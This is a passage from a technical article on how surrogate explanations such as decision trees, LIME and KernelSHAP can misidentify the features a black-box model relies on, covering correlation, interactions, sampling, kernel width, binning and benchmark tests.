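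Two correlated features often have almost the same gain, so which one the surrogate chooses depends on the sample. Suppose the black box refuses half of all applicants, half have late payments and half have prepaid phones. Late payments match the black box's decision for 90% of applicants and prepaid phones for 89%, partly because applicants with prepaid phones also tend to have heavy debts, which the black box penalises too. The two features differ for only 5% of applicants, with late payments matching the decision for 3% and phones for 2%. In samples of 200 applications, phones have the larger gain about a quarter of the time. This falls to about 8% with 1,000 applications and almost never happens with 10,000.

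Groups also shrink as the tree grows. Three levels of even splits divide 1,000 applications into groups of 125, so noise has more influence on the lower splits. A different split near the top also changes the splits below it.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, take advantage of the fact that an analyst can label as many new inputs as she likes. Their test asks whether a fresh sample would lead to the same split. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the gains of the two best splits, and $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance of its estimate from $n$ points, the analyst needs roughly

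$$n>\frac{2z^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $z$ is 1.64 for 95% confidence. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of points. Because close contests can require enormous samples, Zhou and colleagues stop at a fixed maximum and accept whichever split is ahead. They warn that many published surrogate trees may owe more to the particular sample than to the black box.

Bastani and colleagues measured this instability using a random forest, an average of many decision trees, that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. They extracted ten trees from the forest and compared them node by node. With 2,000 new points per split, 52% of corresponding nodes matched, and with 20,000 points 67% did. With an older extraction method, the figures were 22% and 25%. A match required the same threshold as well as the same feature, so the trees probably agreed on features somewhat more often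 than these percentages.

More data makes the choice of split reproducible, but not correct. In the monthly outgoings example, a surrogate fitted to a very large sample would put the same wrong feature at the top every time.

### Size limits and penalties

A tree with 15 splits, each on a single feature, can use at most 15 features. If a black box adds up 30 independent features with equal weights, such a tree must omit at least half of them. The situation was roughly the same in the diabetes study, where Bastani and colleagues showed users a tree with 31 nodes, including leaves, for a model with 384 inputs.

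A small tree doesn't necessarily keep the features that matter most overall, either. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree had a branch that used diagnoses such as nail fungus, none of which was among the forest's 40 most influential features. Abdominal pain, for example, was almost uncorrelated with high risk among all patients (0.008) but negatively correlated with it in that group (−0.098). A physician suggested that patients with these diagnoses had seen a doctor recently and received advice that lowered their risk. The tree showed a pattern that a global ranking had missed, but it was too small to include hundreds of other features.

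Linear surrogates usually stay small by means of a penalty. The lasso chooses coefficients $b_j$ to minimise

$$\tfrac12E(f-g)^2+\lambda\sum_j|b_j|,$$

and a larger $\lambda$ sets more of them to zero. In the example with monthly outgoings, the first feature to receive a coefficient is the one most correlated with $f$, which is again $x_3$. For any $\lambda$ between 0.37 and 0.9, the surrogate contains only $x_3$, a feature the black box ignores.

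The lasso also tends to keep one feature from a highly correlated group, because small errors in the measured covariances can shift weight from one feature to another. This happens even without the penalty. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) considers $f=x_1+x_2$, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is $r$. A linear surrogate with coefficients (1, 1) matches $f$ exactly. But if one feature's measured covariance with $f$ is too high by $\delta$ and the other's is too low by $\delta$, the first coefficient rises by $\delta/(1-r)$ and the second falls by the same amount. At $r=0.999$, errors of 0.001 turn (1, 1) into (2, 0), and the surrogate still has an R squared of 0.9995.

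The lasso's penalty does not restore the even division. As long as neither coefficient is negative, the penalty depends only on their sum, so (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same penalty. If the division that best fits the sample has one negative coefficient, the lasso typically sets that coefficient to zero. Suppose $f$ also has a component with variance 1 that is independent of both features and that no linear surrogate can fit. With 200 applications, $r=0.999$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the lasso drops one of the two features in about six samples out of ten. It is equally likely to drop either one, although the black box relies equally on both.

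### Interactions that a surrogate cannot see

A linear surrogate can miss a feature even when the features are independent and the sample is unlimited. Let $f=x_1x_2$, where the inputs are independent with mean zero. For independent inputs, the best linear coefficient of $x_1$ is its covariance with $f$ divided by its variance, and the covariance is

$$E[x_1\cdot x_1x_2]=E[x_1^2]\,E[x_2]=0.$$

The same holds for $x_2$, so both coefficients are zero and the surrogate is a constant. But changing either input changes the model's output unless the other input is zero, and each feature's interventional Shapley value is $x_1x_2/2$.

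In this case the surrogate has an R squared of zero, so any analyst would see that it fits poorly. But suppose $f=3x_3+x_1x_2$, with three independent inputs of mean zero and variance 1. The linear surrogate $g=3x_3$ then has an R squared of 0.9, yet it omits two of the three features that the black box uses. The surrogate's choice of features also depends on the data distribution. If $x_2$ had a mean of 2, the surrogate's coefficient for $x_1$ would be 2 instead of zero, although the black box would be the same.

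A linear surrogate can miss nonlinear effects of a single feature as well as interactions. Kim and colleagues use a squared term to prove that a feature can have the largest average Shapley value but a linear coefficient of zero. Eshbaugh trained a neural network on $x\sin x$, which is symmetric about zero, for $x$ between −4 and 4, and the linear surrogate explained none of the network's output.

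A tree can represent an interaction, but the step-by-step search that builds the tree may not find it. The lender in the earlier example approves short loans for salaried applicants and long loans for self-employed ones. If the four combinations are equally common, splitting on either feature alone leaves both groups half approved and half refused, so the gain is zero. The procedure of Bastani and colleagues stops when the best gain is zero, so with unlimited data it would return a single leaf. In a finite sample, chance gives every feature a small gain, and the procedure could split first on an irrelevant feature. If it splits first on loan length, it can then split on employment type and reproduce the rule exactly.

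### Where the training points come from

An analyst who fits the surrogate only to observed applications can separate late payments from prepaid phones only if some applicants have one without the other. If none do, the two features have identical gains, and the choice between them depends on something arbitrary, such as column order. If the black box refuses applicants based only on late payments, a single applicant with one feature but not the other is enough to give late payments the larger gain. If the black box is complicated, noise can easily hide the effect of a few such applicants.

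TREPAN, an early method for extracting trees from neural networks, creates new inputs and uses the network to label them (Craven and Shavlik, 1996, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*). To split a group of inputs, it draws a value for each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data, subject only to the conditions that define the group. It considers at least 1,000 points per split, including both training rows and new inputs. It grows the tree where it expects the greatest improvement in fidelity, and in the paper's experiments it stopped at 15 internal nodes. A node can also test whether at least $m$ of $n$ conditions hold, which lets a small tree use more features.

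Drawing the features separately removes their correlations. If 20% of applicants have late payments and the same 20% have prepaid phones, 32% of the new queries will have one but not the other. The black box labels these by late payment, so the gain from phones falls to zero among the new queries. The same procedure would reveal that $f$ does not use monthly outgoings in the earlier example, because their correlation with $f$ would disappear.

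However, TREPAN weakens this advantage by mixing training rows with new points. A group that already has 1,000 training rows meets the minimum without any queries. With the bank's ten thousand applications, the top split could therefore rest entirely on training rows, where phones and late payments coincide. An analyst who wants to separate these two features would do better to require new queries at every split.

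The new queries also include unrealistic applicants. The black box may be extrapolating on these, and the tree may use some of its few splits on them. Craven and Shavlik tested their trees on real held-out cases from four datasets and found that they agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of cases. The trees therefore imitated the networks fairly well on realistic inputs, but these figures don't show whether the queries led to better features.

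As a compromise, Bastani and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data and draw new points from it. Features are independent within each component of the mixture, so the new points reproduce correlations only through differences between components. Whether this separates a feature from its proxy depends on the fit. If one component covers applicants with both a late payment and a prepaid phone, and another covers those with neither, hardly any new points will have one without the other. If a single component covers everyone, such points will be as common as they are in TREPAN. Zhou and colleagues use a kernel density estimate, which amounts to copying observed rows and adding noise.

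| Source of training points | Correlations between features | Separates an exact proxy? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rows | Same as in the data | No |
| Zhou and colleagues' density estimate | Close to those in the data | Only if the added noise breaks the match |
| Bastani and colleagues' mixture | Only between components | Only if some component includes mismatched values |
| TREPAN's new queries | Almost none | Yes |

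Sometimes the black box itself has learned to rely on a correlated feature. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. In theory, the cart's position shouldn't affect the controller's choice, but the tree used it. The simulation always began near the same place, so position and velocity were highly correlated, and the researchers suggest that the controller could use them interchangeably. They used the tree to answer questions about the controller, including one about position, and every answer matched when they checked it against the controller itself. Removing position from the tree because it looked like a proxy would have made the explanation worse.

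### Models of different classes

A surrogate usually belongs to a different class of model from the black box, such as a tree that imitates a neural network. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) studied how much the class affects attributions when two models make the same prediction. It used 24 datasets from fields such as health care, finance and criminal justice, with between 4 and 856 features. On each dataset, Thackshanaramana B trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes), with three random seeds. Thackshanaramana B then compared the models' SHAP attributions in pairs on the cases where all five models agreed, about 68% of the total, for 93,510 comparisons.

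The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two models rank the features identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average was 0.676 between two tree ensembles but 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. Overall, 35.4% of the comparisons fell below 0.5. On an income dataset, the top features were marital status, relationship and occupation for a boosted tree ensemble, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. The two models' top three features differed in 199 of 200 cases where the models made the same prediction.

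A further comparison added neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana B considers a controlled experiment on 20 datasets the strongest evidence. With identical training data, a boosted tree ensemble and a logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, while two boosted ensembles with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. A perfect score with no variation suggests that changing the seed had no effect, so the second comparison was probably between a model and its copy. The figures for different tree algorithms are a fairer benchmark.

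Another concern is that the study used TreeSHAP for trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and the two methods can treat correlated features differently. When Thackshanaramana B used LIME for every model on five datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The paper attributes this to LIME's own linear approximation, but using one method for every model may also have contributed.

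The paper also argues mathematically that the gap persists with unlimited data if the outcome depends on an interaction between features. It compares the best tree model with the best linear model, whose scores must then differ even if many of their yes-or-no decisions coincide. If the scores matched on every input, the Shapley values would match too, whatever the model classes. The study is therefore best read as a warning about agreement on decisions, which is much weaker than agreement on scores for every input.

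Agreement between a tree model and a network was 0.509, only slightly lower than the 0.552 between two networks. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the surrogate were another network. None of these models was trained on another's outputs, and a tree trained on the network's scores might match its attributions better. But the trees in the study were large ensembles, and a tree small enough to read would have to omit more.

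### The range of equally good surrogates

An analyst can ask how much all the good surrogates rely on a feature, instead of trusting just one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, developed this approach for models of real outcomes. They define a Rashomon set as all models in a class whose expected error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among the models in that set. The usual measure of reliance is a form of permutation importance, defined formally in *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019).

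The same idea works for surrogates if the black box's scores replace real outcomes. Let $f=x_2$, let $x_1$ have a correlation of 0.99 with $x_2$, and give both features variance 1. Many linear surrogates $ax_1+bx_2$ then have an R squared of at least 0.98. For a given $a$, the best choice of $b$ leaves a squared error of $a^2(1-0.99^2)$, so $a$ can be anything from −1 to 1. Similarly, $b$ can be anything from 0 to 2. An analyst who reads the coefficients of one such surrogate therefore learns very little about which feature the black box relies on.

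If the range is wide, fidelity on the available data can't determine how important the feature is. If the range stays above zero, every good surrogate in the class needs the feature. The range is itself an estimate, though, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets are unstable when the data change slightly.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* calls it "decision-basis multiplicity" when equally good models make the same prediction from different evidence. The researchers trained pools of 100 neural networks on three tabular and two image datasets, varying the initial weights, the order of the training data, or the units randomly switched off during training. They measured how many top features two networks shared when both predicted the same class.

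Changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap on the tabular data. The differences between the sources of randomness were smaller on the image data. A larger Rashomon set didn't necessarily mean less agreement about features, so analysts need to compare the good models, not just count them. All four attribution methods gave similar patterns, but the researchers caution that different attributions don't prove different causal mechanisms. An analyst who uses a neural network as a surrogate can take the easy precaution of training it from several sets of initial weights and comparing the resulting attributions.

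### Surrogates with a different set of features

So far, the surrogate and the black box have had the same columns of data available. But a surrogate for a language model often uses features that its designer computes from the text and that the model never receives as inputs. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, used this kind of surrogate for models that score school essays. They trained six versions of DeBERTa, a neural network that processes text, to score responses to three writing prompts for Expression and for Conventions. Each prompt had about 12,700 responses.

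They then computed 61 measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, readability, cohesion and mechanics for each response, and fitted random forests to predict DeBERTa's scores from these measures. The forests' R squared on held-out responses ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. Linear surrogates built on groups of the same measures reached only 0.26 to 0.86, even though the researchers scored them on the same responses they were fitted to.

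In all six forests, the most important measure was "cohesion strength", which combines the overlap of words between neighbouring sentences with the estimated number of sentences. "Response completeness", which rises with the number of sentences up to five, also consistently ranked near the top. Both partly measure length, so their names suggest a more specific explanation than the evidence supports. Another measure was labelled "average word frequency" but was computed from word length.

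The Conventions models show how the choice of measures can shape an explanation. Measures linked to the Conventions rubric accounted for only 12% to 18% of the leading features' importance, compared with 90% to 95% for Expression. DeBERTa may have been scoring general quality instead of grammar and punctuation. But the grammar measures were crude, and a forest without a good measure of grammar may use cohesion as a proxy. One researcher drew up the links to the rubric, and they may also be incomplete. Hemenway and Wolfe conclude that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

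Feature reliance doesn't apply directly to such measures. DeBERTa's inputs are pieces of words, and nobody can change a response's cohesion while holding all of them fixed. "The same features" could mean one of several things:

- **DeBERTa's scores are predictable from the measures.** The high R squared supports this, but it is only prediction fidelity. Two responses with the same 61 values always get the same score from the forest, even if one makes sense and the other doesn't.
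- **Edits to a measure change DeBERTa's score.** A researcher could rewrite responses to alter cohesion while keeping length, vocabulary and grammar as constant as possible. This would test a causal claim about the measure, although some measures overlap too much to change separately.
- **DeBERTa computes something like the measure internally.** Testing this requires access to the network's internal activity, and Hemenway and Wolfe make no such claim.

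A researcher can also compare the two models without deciding what cohesion corresponds to in DeBERTa. If $\phi(T)$ denotes the 61 measures of a text $T$, then the forest $g$ and the program that computes the measures together form a model $h(T)=g(\phi(T))$, which takes the same input as DeBERTa. The researcher can delete a sentence, recompute the measures, and compare the change in $h$ with the change in DeBERTa's score. Attribution fidelity is then well defined, with sentences as the features. If deleting a sentence of evidence lowers DeBERTa's score sharply but hardly changes the forest's, the two models depend on different parts of the essay, even if their scores agree closely on complete responses.

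## How a local surrogate chooses its features

The refused customer wants to know what decided her own application, but few old applications are likely to resemble it closely. Most local surrogates therefore use artificial inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the best-known method of this kind. It has six steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of yes-or-no items. In a text, an item is the presence of a word. In an image, it is the visibility of a patch of similar pixels. In a loan application, it is whether a feature stays in the same range as the applicant's own value.
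2. Make thousands of altered copies by switching off items at random. A missing word disappears from the text, and a missing patch turns grey.
3. Run the black box on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Choose at most $K$ items with the lasso, and fit a linear model to them by weighted least squares.
6. Read the coefficients as the explanation.

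Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),$$

where $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, $z'$ is its list of items, and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight, also called the kernel. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ is infinite if the surrogate has more than $K$ non-zero coefficients and zero otherwise.

The list of items limits what the surrogate can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A surrogate built by greying out patches can't explain this model, because the sepia tone isn't confined to any single patch.

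KernelSHAP is a close relative of LIME. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, keep the linear surrogate but drop the penalty and change the weights to

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $M$ is the number of items and $|z'|$ is the number that the copy keeps. With ten items, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. In LIME, by contrast, the weight only falls as more items go missing. The formula gives infinite weight to the full input and to the empty one, so the surrogate must match the black box exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients are then Shapley values.

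### Independent perturbation

LIME switches items off separately, so its copies can have a late payment without a prepaid phone, as TREPAN's new queries can. If the black box relies only on late payments, the prepaid phone therefore gets a coefficient of zero.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) studies LIME's default version for tables, which draws every feature independently, however closely the features correlate in the data. It proves that, for almost any black box and with enough samples, this version gives a coefficient of zero to any feature the black box doesn't rely on.

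Many of the altered copies that LIME creates are unrealistic. Suppose two standard Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.9. In real cases, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, so they differ by more than 1.34 only about 0.3% of the time. If LIME draws the features independently, they differ by that much in 34% of copies, so about a third of its queries to the model concern cases that hardly ever occur.

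Smaller changes reduce this problem. If the two features are equal in the original case and the analyst adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.42. That is within the normal range, and the features still vary separately across the copies. But the copies show only how the black box responds to small changes, and this compromise is impossible if the features are always equal.

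### Independent and conditional Shapley values

The alternative is to fill in missing features with values that fit the known ones. Take the black box $f=x_2$, with the same correlation of 0.9, and a case with $x_1=x_2=1$. The expected output depends on which features are known:

| Known features | Missing values drawn independently | Missing values drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
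| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent values, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1.$$

With conditional values, they are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.9-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.45,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.55.$$

KernelSHAP's regression gives the same result. The surrogate must return 0 for the empty input and 1 for the full one, so its coefficients are $a$ and $1-a$. The two copies that each have one known feature have equal weight, so in the conditional case the regression minimises $(0.9-a)^2+a^2$, which gives $a=0.45$.

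For a general correlation $r$, the conditional value is $r/2$ for the unused feature and $1-r/2$ for the used one. The unused feature's credit therefore grows in proportion to the correlation and does not depend on the black box's formula.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP usually simplifies the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which produces interventional values instead. Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional version correct, so they see this shortcut as an improvement on the definition. The best argument for the conditional version is that it averages the black box's output over realistic cases only, so strange behaviour on impossible applicants can't distort it. Chen and colleagues accept either version depending on the purpose, and call the interventional one "true to the model" and the conditional one "true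 to the data". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third answer, which depends on how the features affect each other in the world. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, as income might cause savings, then raising $x_1$ would raise $x_2$ and therefore the output, so $x_1$ would again get 0.45 in the example. If a third factor causes both, raising $x_1$ would change neither $x_2$ nor the output, so $x_1$ would get zero. This answer is useful to a customer who wants to know what would improve her score, but the analyst has to know the causal relationships.

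Conditional values can lead an analyst to conclude that a surrogate and its black box rely on nearly the same features when they share none. In the same case, the surrogate $g=x_1$ has conditional values of 0.55 and 0.45, and the black box $f=x_2$ has 0.45 and 0.55. Their independent values are clearly different, at 1 and 0 for the surrogate and 0 and 1 for the black box.

### Kernel width

The kernel determines how quickly a copy's weight falls as it departs from the original. In LIME's default version for tables, a copy with $m$ altered features has the weight

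$$\pi_x=e^{-m/(2\nu^2)},$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. Two applicants show how much the width can matter. The first has both a late payment and a court judgment, either of which is enough for a refusal. The second is a salaried applicant for a short loan, from the lender who wants short loans for salaried applicants and long ones for the self-employed. Suppose the analyst queries all four combinations of the two features once for each applicant. If $w$ is the weight of a copy with one altered feature, weighted least squares gives both features a coefficient of $w/(1+w)$ for the first applicant and $(1-w)/(1+w)$ for the second.

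| Kernel width $\nu$ | Late payment and judgment | Loan length and employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 1.06 (default for two features) | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Very wide | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With a narrow kernel, only copies with a single change matter, so the late payment and the judgment both get zero, as they do in leave-one-out ablation. With a very wide kernel, the surrogate averages over both types of employment, so the effect of loan length cancels out. The lender relies on both features in each case, but no single width suits both applicants. KernelSHAP has no width to choose. It gives the first applicant's features ½ each, as before, and the second applicant's features ¼ each if it draws missing values from applicants in general.

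*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) points out that LIME's default width, three quarters of the square root of the number of features, is too large to be truly local. The formula for the weights supports this, because a copy that differs from the original in every feature still has 41% of the weight of an identical copy, regardless of the number of features.

Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless recommend wide kernels, because narrow ones leave too little data. Suppose there are ten features, each divided into four ranges, and 5,000 copies. The effective number of copies, which is the squared total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 4,900 at the default width but between two and three at a width of 0.5. Fitting ten coefficients reliably at that width would take far more than 5,000 queries.

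In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) applied LIME at different widths to a random forest that classified wines. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. A copy with even one altered feature then has a weight below $10^{-21}$, so in effect only the original case counts, and LIME's small default penalty on large coefficients shrinks them all to zero. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features. For a nonlinear model of wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg also saw coefficients change sign as the width varied. An analyst who reports only one width can therefore tell a customer that a feature helped her, even though its coefficient would be negative at another width.

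### Ranges and sampling noise

The default version for tables also divides each feature into four ranges, or bins, that contain equal numbers of training cases. For each copy, it picks a bin for every feature at random and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate doesn't use the value itself, only whether it falls in the same bin as the original. With a wide kernel, a feature's coefficient is then simply

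$$\text{average of } f \text{ inside the bin}-\text{average of } f \text{ outside it},$$

where all the other features vary freely.

LIME's binning can hide a feature on which the black box relies heavily. Suppose a linear black box has a coefficient of $\lambda$ on a feature whose values are evenly spread between −10 and 10, and the case being explained has the value 1. With four bins, the case falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose average is 2.5. The other three bins average −0.83, so the LIME coefficient is $\lambda$ times the difference, or $3.33\lambda$. With five bins, the case falls in the middle one, from −2 to 2. The averages inside and outside that bin are both zero, so the coefficient is zero, however large $\lambda$ is. When Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a linear model with ten features, switching from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

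A sensible reading of the zero is that the feature's value is about average and so pushes the prediction neither way. But someone who reads the coefficients to learn which features the black box relies on would miss this one.

Bins also make explanations change abruptly. With four bins, a case with the value −1 gets a coefficient of $-3.33\lambda$ instead of $+3.33\lambda$, although it differs only slightly from the case above. Conversely, two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation even if their scores differ.

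For linear models, the kernel width doesn't affect the default version's coefficients. It does affect them in a simplified version, which measures distance by the feature values themselves instead of counting changed bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed this version first in *Explaining the Explainer*, and used it to explain $f=10x_1-10x_2$ in a dataset with ten features. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for $x_1$ and −4.1 for $x_2$, although the black box relies on them equally. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ was zero. The weights pull the average of the samples towards the case, and at that width the average of $x_2$ is exactly in the middle of the case's bin. Samples inside and outside the bin then have the same weighted average of $x_2$, so $x_2$ appears to have no effect.

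An analyst can avoid these problems by turning off the bins. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME then recovers the coefficients of a linear black box, given enough samples. However, the explanation is harder to read because it no longer shows whether a particular range of income mattered.

Sampling noise remains in every version. With four bins, a wide kernel and 5,000 copies, the coefficient of an unused feature typically differs from zero by up to 3% of the standard deviation of the black box's output. Noise of this size is usually harmless for features with large effects. But if LIME lists ten features and the black box relies on only two, the other eight are listed only because of noise. An analyst can detect them by repeating the procedure with new copies, because their coefficients will vary around zero.

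### Tests on models with known features

The proofs mostly cover simple black boxes or unlimited samples, so researchers use planted-truth tests to find out how well local surrogates do in practice. In these tests, the researchers already know which features the black box uses.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the first test of whether LIME finds the words a model uses, on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and limited both models to ten words for any one review. LIME then listed ten words for each of the 400 test reviews, using 15,000 altered copies of each. On average, it recovered more than 90% of the words the model used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which removed the most influential word at each step, did much worse on trees, because removing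 one word often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

This is good evidence that LIME finds most of the features a sparse text model uses. But the test measured only recall, the share of used features that appear in the explanation. If a model used four words, LIME could list them along with six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. Bag-of-words models, which only register which words occur, are also a favourable case because the features in LIME's explanations match the models' inputs.

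Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, ran a harder test, using black boxes that were sums of separate terms, each depending on one or more features. Because they knew each term's value, they could check the size of every contribution as well as the choice of features. When a term combined several features, they compared its value with the sum of the contributions the explainer assigned to those features.

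The first test used 2,000 synthetic models. All the explainers became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew. LIME failed to produce an explanation for many of the models, mostly the harder ones, so its average error looks better than it should. The second test used models trained on real data and measured the cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions, which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. The table also includes SHAPR, a tool that estimates conditional Shapley values.

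| Data and model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, additive curves | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| Credit risk, additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| Credit risk, neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

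SHAP's results are less impressive than they look. In an additive model, the independent Shapley values for the features in a term add up to the term's value minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer added the average back before comparing, so exact Shapley values would have had zero error by construction. The test does show that SHAP computes these values accurately, but it is unfair to SHAPR, which estimates a different quantity and is designed to credit correlated features.

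LIME's errors are harder to excuse. Some of them must come from fitting straight lines to curves, but on the credit data its contributions were almost unrelated to the true ones. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) describes a similar test in which LIME gave several contributions the wrong sign.

Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the explainers that best predicted the black box's output gave the most faithful contributions. The rank correlation between prediction fidelity and the faithfulness of the contributions ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the seven models. These figures are rough because each ranking included at most five explainers, but they suggest that prediction fidelity is an unreliable guide to which local surrogate to trust.

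A later test reached a much less favourable verdict on SHAP. Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues, in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, used a neural network that ranks search results by adding up a separate score for each of 100 features. They explained the documents that the network ranked second and tenth for 20 queries. Their main measure combined the overlap between the true and estimated top features over every length of list. For documents ranked second, with 5,000 samples, the scores were:

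| Method | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| LIME | 1.94 |
| SHAP | 1.96 |
| Random order | 1.93 |
| LIME variant with Gaussian noise around the document | 2.44 |

For these documents, the ten features that most often topped the true rankings included none of the ten that most often topped SHAP's rankings. The same was true of LIME.

SHAP was almost perfect on one set of additive models and no better than chance on another, most likely because the studies defined the correct scores differently. A feature that adds 2 points to every document has a large score, but its Shapley value is zero because its contribution never differs from the average. Carmichael and Scheirer corrected for this, but Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues don't mention a correction. If they made none, their result is weak evidence of whether SHAP finds the features that distinguish one document from another. The comparison between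 versions of LIME is more informative. Versions that sampled around the document in the original features mostly beat those that used bins, as expected from the analysis of bins. But they also used different labels and skipped a feature-selection step, so the sampling may not explain the whole gain.

Smith and colleagues compared the effects of correlation and interaction using formulas with only four variables:

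$$y=2x_1+3x_2+x_3+x_4\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=2x_1+3x_2+x_3x_4.$$

The researchers generated 1,000 cases from each formula, once with independent variables and once with $x_1$ and $x_2$ perfectly correlated. They then trained a random forest on each dataset and averaged the LIME and SHAP explanations over all cases. Correlation made the explanations less accurate, but the interaction between $x_3$ and $x_4$ reduced their accuracy more.

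However, they compared the explanations with Shapley values for the formula, not for the forest. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are perfectly correlated, the forest can use either, so an explanation faithful to the forest could score badly. The same objection applies to the finding about interactions, since a forest trained on 1,000 cases may reproduce $x_3x_4$ poorly. That finding does agree with the results of Carmichael and Scheirer, who explained the models themselves.

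### Recent variants of LIME

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list more than a dozen proposed improvements to LIME, some with different sampling and others with more flexible surrogates. They add their own, which replaces the linear model with a neural version of a decision tree. They judge it by its R squared on altered copies, by its stability when they repeat the procedure, and by whether similar cases get similar explanations. None of these measures tests whether the surrogate relies on the same features as the model. A surrogate that gave prepaid phones as the reason in every run and for every similar applicant would have perfect scores for stability and similarity, even if the model did not use that feature.

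Shrestha and colleagues use prediction error alone. Their variant draws copies close to the case and fits a surrogate made of joined straight segments, which can also include interactions. On five datasets, its error was on average 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON is an earlier variant that samples the same way but fits a linear surrogate.

Prediction error on these copies provides some information about features, and more than it would on old applications. The sampling makes the features almost independent, so Panin's bound for independent features roughly applies. Under that bound, the total Sobol indices of the surrogate and the black box can differ by at most $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. In practice, the fit may be too poor for the bound to help. For a neural network trained on wine data, the average error at LIME's default width was 0.202 for the new variant and 0.499 for LIME,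 on probabilities between 0 and 1. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so an error of 0.202 means an $R^2$ of at most 0.84. The bound then allows the indices to differ by 0.4, so the surrogate could omit a feature responsible for 40% of the variation in the black box's output. LIME's error is about as large as the largest error a surrogate could make by always returning the black box's average, so at that width the bound excludes almost nothing for LIME.

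## What follows when a surrogate names the wrong features

A surrogate that names the wrong features can lead people to condemn a model for something it doesn't do, or to approve one they would reject if they understood it. The dispute over the COMPAS risk score may be a case of a model being wrongly condemned. There is clearer evidence of wrongful approval, which Lakkaraju and Bastani produced in an experiment with law students.

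### ProPublica's regression

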